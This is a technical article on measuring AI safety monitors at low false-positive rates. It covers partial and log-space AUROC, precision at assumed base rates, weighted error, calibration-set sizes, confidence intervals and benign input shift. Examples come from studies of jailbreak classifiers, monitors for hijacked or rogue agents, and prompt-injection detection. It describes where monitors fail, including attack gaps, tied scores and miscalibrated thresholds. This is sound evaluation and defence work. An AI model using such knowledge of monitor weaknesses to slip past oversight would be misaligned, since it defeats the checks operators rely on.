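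Dividing the area by α gives the mean TPR over the range, a value between 0 and 1. This is also the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless case from the highest-scoring fraction α of harmless cases. *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) computes it this way for detectors of abnormal machine sounds, with an α of 10%. It pairs each of the highest-scoring 10% of normal recordings with every abnormal recording and counts how often the abnormal one scores higher.

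McClish's standardized version puts random guessing at 0.5 and perfect detection at 1, as AUROC does:

standardized pAUC = ½ · [1 + (pAUC − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)]

The two invented detectors with an AUROC of 0.75 show how much the raw and standardized areas differ. The all-or-nothing detector ranks half of the attacks above every harmless case and the rest at random, so its TPR is 0.5 + 0.5 · FPR. At an α of 0.01, its raw area is 0.5 · 0.01 + 0.25 · 0.01² = 0.005025, and its standardized area is ½ · (1 + 0.004975/0.00995) = 0.75. The weak-evidence detector's scores follow two normal distributions, and numerical integration gives a raw area of about 0.0005 at the same α.

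| Version, at α = 0.01 | All-or-nothing | Weak-evidence | Random guessing | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw area | 0.00503 | 0.00050 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Divided by α (mean TPR) | 0.503 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Standardized | 0.750 | 0.523 | 0.500 | 1 |

Unlike AUROC, all three versions rank the detectors correctly for an operator with a small budget, though they show very different gaps. The all-or-nothing detector catches ten times as many attacks on average over this range, but its standardized score is 0.75, compared with 0.52 for the other detector. When α is small, the standardized value is close to (1 + mean TPR)/2, so a detector that catches nothing still scores 0.497.

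Papers and software use the name "pAUC" for more than one of these versions. *Stemma* (2026), which tests whether one language model descends from another, reports the standardized version at an α of 5%. The *roc_auc_score* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, also returns it when the user sets a maximum FPR. The sound-detection paper uses the same name for the mean TPR. A pAUC of 0.52 therefore means that a detector catches about half of the harmful cases in the range if it is the mean TPR, but about 5% if it is the standardized version. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, adds a two-way version, which counts only the part of the area where the TPR is also above a chosen minimum.

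### Weighting each factor of ten equally

pAUC weights every false-positive rate in its range equally, as AUROC does between 0 and 1. With an α of 1%, nine tenths of the weight goes to rates between 0.1% and 1%. Suppose a detector catches nothing until the FPR reaches 0.1% and 90% of attacks from there on. Its mean TPR up to 1% is 0.81, which looks good, but an operator who can only accept an FPR of 0.05% would catch nothing with it. Lowering α to 0.1% creates the same problem at rates ten times lower, since nine tenths of the weight then goes to rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

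Log-space AUROC avoids this by putting the FPR on a logarithmic axis. Between a lower rate a and an upper rate b, and divided by the width of the range so that a perfect detector gets 1, it is

log-space AUROC = [1 / ln(b/a)] · ∫ₐᵇ TPR(f)/f df

Dividing by f gives lower rates more weight, so that each tenfold range of rates counts equally. Between 0.1% and 10%, rates below 1% get half of the weight. Over this range, the all-or-nothing detector scores 0.511 and the weak-evidence detector scores 0.120.

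The measure comes from drug discovery, where programs rank huge collections of molecules by how likely each is to bind to a target, and the useful candidates have to be near the top of the list. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) credits the measure to Mysinger and Shoichet in 2010. *Deep Learning for Virtual Screening* (2020) explains that the lower limit a can't be zero because a logarithmic axis extends infinitely far toward zero, which would make the area infinite.

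The score also depends on the limits chosen for the false-positive rate. Random guessing scores about 0.0215 between 0.1% and 10%, but about 0.145 between 0.1% and 100%, the range that *Enrichment Score* (2022) uses to derive the measure. Two log-space AUROCs are comparable only if they cover the same range.

### Anthropic's comparison of cheap monitors

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used log-space AUROC between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10% to look for cheaper monitors at Anthropic. Using one Claude model to screen another can add about 25% to the cost of running the screened model, so they wanted to know how much of the protection they could get by reusing computations that model already performs.

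All their monitors read only the user's prompt and look for attempts to get information about biological weapons. The team trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test cases were about 4,000 altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from outside testers that had led a Claude model to give a harmful answer.

They chose this measure because they considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and found the TPR at a single FPR too noisy. Averaging over the range gave them one steadier number per monitor, which they could plot against the amount of computation the monitor required. They also averaged the scores of the trained models over three orderings of the training data.

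The costs below are percentages of the guarded model's own computation. Some are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its architecture confidential.

| Monitor | Approximate cost | Log-space AUROC, compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About level with a classifier costing 25% |
| Probe on an added question about the prompt | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
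| Probe with a running average over the prompt | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the average of the whole prompt | 0.1% | Below a classifier costing 0.6% |

A single number per monitor was most useful for comparing two-stage cascades. On harmless traffic, a cascade uses the compute of its first stage plus f times the compute of its second, where f is the share of harmless prompts passed on. If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as that model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 · 100%, or 5.1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues varied f for each first stage and calculated the log-space AUROC of the whole cascade for each value. The best cascades used less than a tenth as much compute as the large classifier alone, without a significant loss in performance.

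Log-space AUROC is steadier than the TPR at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but it still depends heavily on a small number of harmless cases. False-positive rates between 0.1% and 1% get half of the weight, and the curve in that range depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless cases. In a test set with 5,000 harmless prompts, 50 of them would determine half of the result.

The range also goes no lower than 0.1%, whereas the monitor that Anthropic later tried on live traffic flagged 0.05% of that traffic for refusal. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, which has many harmless prompts that look dangerous. The team expected much higher false-positive rates on OR-Bench than on typical traffic. A threshold that flags 1% of the harmless test prompts might therefore flag a far smaller share of ordinary requests, but the log-space AUROC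 doesn't measure that share.

The number also doesn't measure how well the monitors would perform against attackers who target them. The outside testers had attacked other systems without knowing about these monitors, and the team warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack.

### When the curves cross

If one detector's ROC curve is above another's at every FPR, all of these areas rank the two the same way. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the range and on the axis. For example, a steady detector might catch 40% of attacks at every FPR up to 10%, while a late one catches none below an FPR of 1% and 60% from there to 10%.

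| Summary | Steady detector | Late detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TPR up to 1% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Mean TPR up to 3% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mean TPR up to 10% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With the same data and an α of 10%, the late detector clearly wins on a linear axis and the steady one wins on a logarithmic axis, so an evaluator could choose the axis that favors the detector they prefer. Real detectors also change rank at low false-positive rates, as the linear probe and MTK did on Llama 3 between budgets of 1% and 5%.

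Plotting both curves on a logarithmic axis shows whether they cross, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues published such a plot alongside their scores. Without a plot, it is best to fix the range of false-positive rates before seeing any results, based on the rates operators might use.

### Precision-recall area

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Its area (AUPRC) is an average of precision in which each threshold counts according to how much recall it adds:

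AUPRC = Σₖ (TPRₖ − TPRₖ₋₁) · precisionₖ

AUPRC depends on how common harm is, because precision does. Random guessing gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful cases in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues show the effect with four detectors of hijacked agents. About half of their test set is attacks (831, against 825 harmless or merely suspicious-looking runs), and they calculated what the AUPRC would be if attacks were rarer. They used the precision formula, which gives precision at any prevalence from the TPR and FPR, so they didn't have to discard any attacks. An earlier version of their study did discard attacks, which made the confidence interval for one detector about two and a half times as wide.

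| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC, 1% attacks | AUPRC, 2% attacks | AUPRC, 10% attacks | Precision at the chosen threshold, 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.403 | 0.054 |
| Regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 | 0.076 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 | 0.083 |
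| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.102 | 0.020 |

The same scores from the regression on behaviour and tools give an AUPRC of 0.156 or 0.523, depending only on the assumed share of attacks. An AUPRC published without that share means very little, and AUPRCs from test sets with different shares are not comparable.

AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's goal, has a higher AUROC than the regression on behaviour and, at the chosen thresholds, higher precision. Yet its AUPRC is lower at every prevalence in the table, so the two ROC curves must cross. When attacks are rare, precision can be high only where the FPR is tiny, so AUPRC is higher for the detector with the fewest harmless runs among its very highest scores. At thresholds set to catch about 80% of attacks, AlignmentCheck is better, with 185 alarms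 per thousand runs against the regression's 294.

### Precision at a stated base rate

An evaluator can also skip the averaging and report precision at one threshold for an assumed prevalence, or base rate. Many readers will find this the easiest number to understand, because it is the share of alarms that are worth reading. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of agents that go astray, gives an example. A language model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test set, so its precision was

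0.954 · 0.081 / (0.954 · 0.081 + 0.056 · 0.919) ≈ 0.60

A detector based on fixed patterns had a recall of 86%, but it flagged 78% of harmless runs, and its precision was only 8.9%.

*StepShield* describes 8.1% as a realistic base rate. The judge's precision is 60% at that rate, but it would be 1.7% if only one run in a thousand went wrong. Operators rarely know the true base rate, so evaluators should report precision at several rates rather than at one that makes the detector look good.

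Precision at a stated base rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test set. The regression on behaviour and tools flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. For the same detector and threshold, and an attack rate of 2%, Abbasi and colleagues calculated a precision of 0.117 if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 0.039 if all are hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 in the table assumes that 27% of the harmless runs are hard negatives.

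### Expected cost

An operator who can say how bad each kind of error is can combine the two rates into an expected cost. If a false alarm costs F and a missed attack costs M, the expected cost per request is

cost = (1 − π) · F · FPR + π · M · (1 − TPR), where π is the prevalence

Unlike an area, this formula lets the operator pick a threshold by comparing the cost at each one and choosing the lowest. Gao says the operator can aim either to catch as much as possible while keeping the FPR under a limit, or to maximise the benefit of detections minus the cost of false alarms and of running the monitor. Gao uses the limit because the experiments didn't measure the cost of a review or a wrongly blocked action.

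Kramár and colleagues, whose probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini, Google's language model, used their weights of 50, 5 and 2 to compare monitors as well as to set thresholds:

weighted error = (50 · A + 5 · B + 2 · C) / 57

- A is the FPR on ordinary traffic, averaged over short prompts and very long ones.
- B is the share of attacks missed, averaged over five sets of attacks.
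- C is the FPR on hard harmless cases, which are legitimate questions and conversations about security that resemble attacks.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the monitor, A was 0.5%, B 11.5% and C 16.9%. The weighted error is (50 · 0.5% + 5 · 11.5% + 2 · 16.9%) / 57, or 2.04%, the lowest in the main comparison. Misses (B) account for about half of this error, although they have a tenth of the weight of ordinary false alarms (A), because monitors miss attacks much more often than they flag ordinary prompts. This calculation matches the figure in the paper. The published formula could also be read as weighting each data set separately, which would give Flash 3.14%.

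A small weighted error can still be a bad result. A monitor that never flags anything has no false alarms and misses every attack, so its weighted error is 5/57, or 8.8%. Two of the sixteen monitors compared did worse than that, with 21.9% and 38.1%, because they flagged a large share of very long ordinary prompts. A third was barely better, at 8.6%. Because the weighted error is an average, a monitor can also score well overall and still do badly on one kind of input. One probe had a weighted error of 3.5% even though it missed 88% of the attacks placed in very long prompts.

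The weights also determine the best threshold. Leaving the hard cases aside, false alarms have a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, so lowering the threshold reduces the error only while each additional percentage point of FPR catches more than ten additional percentage points of attacks. The weak-evidence detector reaches that limit at an FPR of about 0.19%, where it catches 2.6% of attacks. Its error there is 9.03%, against 9.09% for flagging nothing, so by this measure it is almost worthless. The all-or-nothing detector does best with a threshold just above every harmless case, where it catches half of the attacks and has an error of 4.5%.

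### How much depends on the weights

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, which led to fewer false alarms but very high miss rates. They then raised the weight to 5 and published the results under both weightings. With the original weight, Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from first place to eighth, partly because the team reset the other monitors' thresholds to suit each weighting. Flash returns a verdict rather than a score, so it has no threshold to adjust and its error rates were the same both times. With a weight of 5 on misses, the probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and missed 9% of short attacks. With a weight of 1, it flagged 0.2% and missed 17%.

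The weights also hide an assumption about prevalence. Comparing them with the cost formula gives

M / F = (weight on misses / weight on false alarms) · (1 − π) / π

Under the Gemini weights, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms when 10 in a million requests are harmful, but only as much as 100 when one in a thousand is. An operator who uses these weights for a service with a different share of attacks therefore also changes how much a missed attack matters relative to a false alarm.

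Errors can also be combined by taking the largest of several weighted error rates. The team scored probe designs this way when it used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having a language model rewrite them, to search for better ones. Under this measure, unlike an average, good results on other data sets can't offset a very bad result on one. The team also tried a measure with hard limits on the false-positive rate, but found it too confusing because the score jumped when a monitor crossed a limit. However, operators with a fixed number of reviewers do face such a limit, and using a weighted sum may select a threshold whose false-positive rate exceeds it.

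### Which summary to use

Log-space AUROC is a good default for comparing designs if the eventual budget is unknown and could be anywhere between, say, 0.1% and 10%. If the budget is known to within a factor of two or three, the mean TPR up to that budget is easier to interpret. Developers who use an area as a training target should also check the TPR at the budget itself, since Gao's refusal probe caught less at a 5% budget after training aimed at that budget. To interpret any reported area, readers need the range, the version and the score of random guessing.

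No area under the ROC curve helps an operator choose a threshold. Evaluators calculate areas from the test cases, which assumes that the operator can set a threshold that gives exactly the intended FPR on those cases. In practice, the operator sets the threshold using other data, so the FPR on the test cases may differ from the target. Gao set thresholds for a 10% FPR budget on monitors for hijacked agents, and the main monitors flagged between 18.7% and 20.0% of the harmless test cases. An operator with a fixed review capacity should maximise the TPR within the budget, and one who can assign costs to both kinds of error should minimise the expected cost. Either way, the operator has to check the result at the chosen threshold on fresh data.

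Outside readers, such as regulators or customers, need rates they can convert into numbers of alarms and missed attacks. The TPR for each family of attack meets this need if, as Tehabsim and colleagues recommend, it is reported with the realized FPR on harmless traffic like that of the deployed system. Precision at two or three base rates also shows what share of the alarms would be genuine. A weighted error is the least suitable summary for these readers unless the underlying rates are published as well. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an error of 2.04% but misses about one attack in nine.

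## How much harmless data a low false-positive rate needs

When the FPR is low, both the threshold and any estimate of the FPR depend on the highest-scoring harmless cases, and even a large test set can contain very few of them.

### Counting expected false alarms

Suppose a monitor's true FPR is α and an evaluator runs it on n independent harmless cases. The number of false alarms has mean nα and variance nα(1 − α). As a share of the FPR itself, the standard error of the measured FPR is

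relative standard error = √((1 − α) / (nα)) ≈ 1/√(nα)

The precision of a measured false-positive rate depends almost entirely on nα, the expected number of false alarms. With 25 expected false alarms, the relative error is about 20%, so roughly 95% of measurements fall within 40% of the true rate. The last three columns give the number of harmless cases needed.

| Expected false alarms | Relative standard error | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.01% |
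|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 25 | 20% | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

With Karne's 10,000 harmless prompts, the relative error in a measured FPR of 1% is 10%. With the 2,160 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues used, the relative error is 22% at an FPR of 1% and 68% at an FPR of 0.1%, where an evaluator would expect only about two false alarms.

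Operators of large services can get this much data easily. On a service with 1,000,000 requests a day, a shadow deployment collects 250,000 in six hours. These requests are unlabelled, but if 10 in a million are harmful, the sample should contain only two or three harmful requests, compared with 25 expected false alarms at an FPR of 0.01%. Researchers without access to live traffic must rely on public collections, and few of their test sets support claims about rates below 0.1%.

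If a monitor raises no false alarms, the measured FPR is zero and the formula gives no useful estimate of the error. In this case, the rule of three says that the true FPR is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound is the rate f at which n harmless cases would all pass without an alarm only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n. Showing that an FPR is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless cases with no alarms. Gao's probe for hijacked agents flagged none of 75 harmless cases, which is compatible with an FPR of up to 4%.

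Drug-safety researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For a monitor, a subgroup might be prompts in one language. If the monitor flags none of 60 harmless prompts in Welsh, its FPR on Welsh could still be 5%.

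### The threshold is an estimate too

An operator who sets a threshold from calibration data does not know exactly what FPR it will produce. Suppose the operator flags every case that scores above the k-th highest of n calibration scores. If the scores are continuous and live harmless traffic resembles the calibration set, then

true FPR ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1)

Each calibration score corresponds to a share of harmless traffic that scores higher. For any detector, these n shares are random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true FPR at the threshold is the k-th smallest share, which therefore has this Beta distribution.

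Conformal methods set thresholds with a statistical guarantee, but usually the guarantee is only that the FPR stays within the budget on average. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that this controls the mean of the FPR's Beta distribution across calibration sets, but not how often an unlucky set gives a bad threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company with one expensive calibration set. The guarantee averages over many companies with different sets, so a company with an unlucky set can still exceed its FPR budget.

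With 200 calibration cases and an FPR budget of 1%, the operator can set the threshold at the second-highest score, so the threshold depends on about two prompts. The mean FPR is 2/201, just under 1%, but the true FPR has a 40% chance of exceeding 1% and a 9% chance of exceeding 2%. The simpler quantile rule, which leaves two of the 200 scores above the threshold, uses the third-highest score and has a mean FPR of 1.5%. To keep the mean within the budget, the operator should use the kth-highest score, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down, n is the number of calibration cases and α is the budget. The two rules differ very little once n is in the thousands.

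The next table gives the range that contains the true FPR nine times out of ten when the operator chooses k in this way.

| Calibration cases | Budget of 1% | Budget of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.18% to 2.35% | none possible |
| 1,000 | 0.54% to 1.57% | 0.005% to 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.84% to 1.17% | 0.05% to 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 0.95% to 1.05% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

With 200 harmless calibration cases, even a threshold at the highest score has a mean FPR of 0.5%, so reaching a mean FPR of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true FPR as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the mean FPR and n is the number of calibration cases. The relative spread is therefore about 1/√(nα), the same as for a measured FPR. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 calibration cases, a threshold set for a 1% FPR can still have a true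 FPR above 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of this is about 3%.

An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying within the budget has to choose a stricter threshold. For a budget of 1% and 1,000 calibration cases, the threshold has to be the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest, which halves the mean FPR to 0.5% but loses some true detections. With 10,000 cases the mean FPR is 0.84%, so less of the budget goes unused. With fewer than 299 cases, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold to be 95% sure.

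An FPR measured on separate test cases contains sampling error from both the calibration set and the test set. Tehabsim and colleagues had about 1,000 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts. At a 1% budget, about 10 and 5 of these are expected to exceed the threshold, so the relative error is √(1/10 + 1/5), or about 55%. Chance alone could explain most of the range in their realized FPRs, from 0.4% to 2.0%. For another experiment, with a 5% budget and 200 calibration prompts, they calculated that a realized FPR of up to about 9% could be due to chance.

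Evaluators who choose the threshold on the test cases do not see this variation. Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds this way for their main results, and they warn that this makes their scores for timely detection optimistic. Those scores count a flag only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. When they fixed the thresholds on separate calibration cases, the scores of one set of monitors fell by about 0.12 on average on attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. The calibration set was a tenth of the harmless runs, or about 58 runs for this type of attack, so the threshold for a 10% false-positive rate depended on about six runs.

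### Small changes in FPR, large changes in TPR

An error in the FPR matters more when the ROC curve is steep at the threshold. The steepest published example is MTK's result for the suffix family on Llama 2. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the TPR rose from 0.114 to 1.000 as the realized FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. On their 500 harmless test prompts, those FPRs correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms, a difference of only 11 prompts.

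If an operator sets a 5% threshold from 200 calibration cases, the true FPR is between 2.7% and 7.7% nine times out of ten. Two operators with the same detector and budget could therefore get opposite results for this family. In contrast, small changes to the threshold do not alter MTK's failure on the same family for Llama 3. A plot of TPR against FPR around the budget distinguishes these two situations, which a single TPR at a 5% budget does not.

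### Tied scores

The Beta distribution applies when no two cases have the same score, but monitors that rate suspicion from 1 to 10 produce many ties. If the operator flags only scores strictly above the threshold, ties can't raise the FPR above what the Beta distribution predicts, but they can make it much lower, and the monitor then makes fewer true detections.

Ties at the top of the scale are worse, because if a share φ of harmless cases gets the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything has an FPR of at least φ. If φ exceeds the allowed FPR, the monitor has no usable threshold. Averaging five ratings gives 46 possible scores instead of ten, but it doesn't help when a harmless case gets a 10 on all five. Monitors for agents are especially prone to ties at the top, because each run contains many messages and a single message with the top score is enough to flag the run.

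Two of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, both based on Gemma 4 26B, had this problem with prompt injection, in which a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction. The FPR budget was 10%, but the lowest FPRs the two monitors could reach were 63% and 86%. Pramod and colleagues mark both as having no operating point and report the lowest reachable FPR instead of a recall. Reporting a recall of zero would be less informative because it would suggest that the monitors were strict, when they actually flag most harmless runs.

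The harmless runs in this test also contained a malicious instruction, which the agent ignored. Both monitors rated the content of the conversation, which probably explains the high scores. A third monitor, which read the same conversation but rated only the agent's latest action, met the budget with a recall of 0.997. Finer scores alone would not have fixed the other two, because their AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.51 were close to chance.

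An operator could lower the first monitor's false-positive rate to 10% by flagging a random 16% of the runs with the top score, but this would also flag only 16% of the harmful runs with that score. If the operator can access the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, using that as the score is better because it varies continuously. Pramod and colleagues do this for their guard models.

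### Confidence intervals for the true-positive rate

An estimate of TPR at a fixed FPR has two sources of error, because the harmless cases determine the threshold and the harmful cases determine the share caught. With m harmful cases, n harmless ones and an ROC curve of slope s at the budget, the variance in large samples is approximately

variance of TPR ≈ TPR · (1 − TPR)/m + s² · α(1 − α)/n

At an FPR of 1%, the weak-evidence detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has a TPR of 0.085, and its ROC curve has a slope of 5.8. With 500 cases of each kind, the harmful cases contribute a standard error of 0.012 and the harmless cases 0.026, for a combined standard error of 0.029. Collecting ten times as many harmless cases would lower the combined error to 0.015, while collecting ten times as many harmful cases would lower it only to 0.026.

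Evaluators often compute a confidence interval for the TPR at an FPR of exactly 1% from the harmful cases alone, for example with the Wilson formula, a standard interval for a proportion. This interval is too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about which threshold gives that FPR. It is correct for the TPR at one particular threshold, so an operator whose threshold is already in use can report it beside a separate interval for the FPR.

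*An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) recommends a bootstrap over both classes. The evaluator resamples the harmless and harmful cases separately, with replacement, then recomputes the threshold and the TPR, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting TPRs is the confidence interval.

They tested both intervals on scores simulated from two normal distributions, with 30 or 60 cases in each class and 1,000 repetitions. A correct 95% interval should contain the true TPR in 95% of the repetitions.

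| Cases per class | FPR | Expected false alarms | True TPR | Mean estimate | Wilson coverage | Bootstrap coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.27% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 37% | 40% |
| 30 | 2.15% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 59% | 84% |
| 60 | 2.15% | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 60% | 91% |
| 60 | 6.7% | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 72% | 96% |

The bootstrap works well with four expected false alarms but badly with 0.2. Resampling can't produce a harmless score higher than the highest one in the data, so the threshold for an FPR of 0.27% comes out too low and the estimated TPR too high. In the first row, the estimate is more than double the true TPR. Estimating TPR at an FPR of 0.01% from 2,000 harmless cases also gives 0.2 expected false alarms, so researchers who do this should expect a similar bias in the detector's favour.

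Other methods help with milder versions of the problem. When there are few labelled cases or the TPR is near 0 or 1, the resampled estimates are skewed. *ssROC* (2023), a method for evaluating algorithms that identify diseases in medical records, computes the interval for log(TPR/(1 − TPR)) and converts it back, which gave the best coverage overall in its tests. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) describes an approach that avoids resampling. For a monitor, it computes an interval for the FPR, finds the thresholds that correspond to its two ends, computes a TPR interval at each threshold and takes the range that covers both. The result is usually conservative, though its coverage depends on the width of the FPR interval.

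An evaluator who only wants to compare designs can reduce the noise by averaging over a range of false-positive rates, as log-space AUROC does. No interval accounts for attacks missing from the test set. Tehabsim and colleagues say that their bootstrap intervals describe only the families they collected.

### Correlated and mislabelled cases

All these formulas assume that cases are independent. If 25,000 harmless messages come from 1,000 users, a user with an unusual style may cause many false alarms. With b messages per user and a correlation ρ between alarms on the same user's messages, the variance of the measured FPR is multiplied by 1 + (b − 1)ρ. For 25 messages per user and a ρ of 0.2, that factor is 5.8, so the 25,000 messages give about as much precision as 4,300 independent ones. At an FPR of 0.1%, the relative error is then 48% instead of 20%.

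Fogliato and colleagues studied the same problem in systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. In one simulation, with 50 people and five images of each, two algorithms had identical error rates, but intervals that ignored the correlation could have led a reader to conclude that one was worse. For monitors, the evaluator should resample whole users or conversations and keep all of a user's messages on the same side of the split between calibration and test data. Every bootstrap that Fogliato and colleagues tested gave intervals that were too narrow when the error rate was near zero, even when it resampled people. They recommend a Wilson interval whose variance accounts for the correlation. Harmful cases can be correlated too, as the prompts in the suffix family are.

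Labelling errors matter more as the FPR falls. If a share ε of the supposedly harmless pool is really harmful, then

measured FPR = (1 − ε) · FPR + ε · TPR

With an ε of 0.1% and a TPR of 0.9, a monitor with a true FPR of 0.01% appears to have an FPR of 0.1%. If the operator uses such a pool to set a threshold for a 0.1% FPR, most of the cases above the threshold are harmful. The threshold is then too high, so the monitor raises fewer false alarms than the 0.1% target allows and misses more attacks. The effect is larger for better monitors because they give the mislabelled cases higher scores.

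Public chat logs are one source of labeling errors. Tehabsim and colleagues used automatically generated labels to identify harmless WildChat prompts. Removing the prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak hardly changed the realized FPRs at a 5% budget. But a rate of labeling errors that is negligible at 5% can account for most of the measured false positives at 0.1%.

Reviewers can correct most of the damage from labelling errors by reading only the highest-scoring cases labelled harmless, perhaps a hundred. They should see these cases mixed with others and without the scores, or they may wrongly count the monitor's false alarms as real detections. Statisticians have also developed methods that model the labelling errors, such as the one in *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026). Its bootstrap refits the whole model to each resample, because holding one fitted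 parameter fixed made the confidence intervals much too narrow.

### Extrapolating from a fitted distribution

A developer with 200 harmless cases could fit a distribution to their scores and calculate the threshold for an FPR of 0.01%. For a normal distribution, that threshold is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow the fitted distribution, this method uses the data efficiently, since every case helps to estimate the mean and standard deviation.

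The risk is that the true distribution has a different tail. Suppose the scores have the same mean and standard deviation but follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks similar in the middle and produces more extreme values. The thresholds from the normal fit then give these rates:

| Intended FPR | True FPR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.52% | 5 |
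| 0.01% | 0.24% | 24 |

The error grows as the threshold moves further from the bulk of the data. About six in ten samples of 200 cases would contain no score above the strictest threshold, so the developer would see no sign of the problem.

Collecting more data does not remove the bias that comes from assuming the wrong score distribution. When Dowd and colleagues fitted normal distributions to exponential scores, the estimated ROC curve was biased, and it remained biased when they doubled the sample from 30 to 60 per class. Even when the scores were normal, the intervals from the normal fit contained the true TPR too rarely near the ends of the curve. A model that assumed only the shape of the ROC curve, not the distributions of the scores, had little bias on the exponential data.

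Another compromise is to smooth the data without choosing a specific formula. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) assumes only that the logarithm of each score density is concave, which allows many shapes with a single peak. Its intervals did better than those of an existing bootstrap method where the TPR was high and samples were small. But the assumption rules out heavy tails like that of the t distribution, which are the most likely to exceed a false-positive budget.

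The safest way to use a fitted tail is to set a provisional threshold, which the operator checks on live traffic before any alarm has consequences. In the example, the first 10,000 harmless requests during this check would produce about 24 alarms instead of the expected one.

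## How harmless changes in input raise false alarms

An operator sets the threshold using harmless cases from one period and applies it to whatever users send afterwards. New users may write in another language, paste in longer documents or ask about a subject that was rare before. Such a benign shift brings no extra harm, but it can push the scores of more harmless cases past the threshold, causing more false alarms than the operator allowed for.

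### How a small rise in scores multiplies false alarms

Suppose that a monitor's scores on harmless traffic follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its scores on attacks have mean 3 and the same spread. The operator picks the threshold t that a share α of harmless scores exceeds. If a benign shift raises the harmless mean by δ and the operator leaves the threshold alone, then

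realized FPR = 1 − Φ(t − δ)

The table gives the result when the mean score rises by one standard deviation. Its last two columns give the result when the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5.

| Budget | Threshold | FPR after the mean rises by 1 | Factor | FPR after the spread grows to 1.5 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.2% | 9 | 6.0% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.8% | 18 | 2.0% | 20 |
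| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.33% | 33 | 0.66% | 66 |

Suppose a detector's threshold is set for a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a service with 1,000,000 requests a day. If the scores of harmless requests rose by one standard deviation, false alarms would go from 1,000 a day to about 18,000, even though a harmless request from the new traffic would outscore one from the old traffic only 76% of the time. A review team sized for 1,000 alarms a day could read one in eighteen of them.

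False alarms multiply more at stricter budgets because a normal curve falls off ever more steeply. At the threshold t, the shifted curve is e^(δt − δ²/2) times as high as the original, and this ratio grows with t. The average score is a poor warning sign, since in the columns for a wider spread it stays the same while false alarms at the strictest budget multiply by 66.

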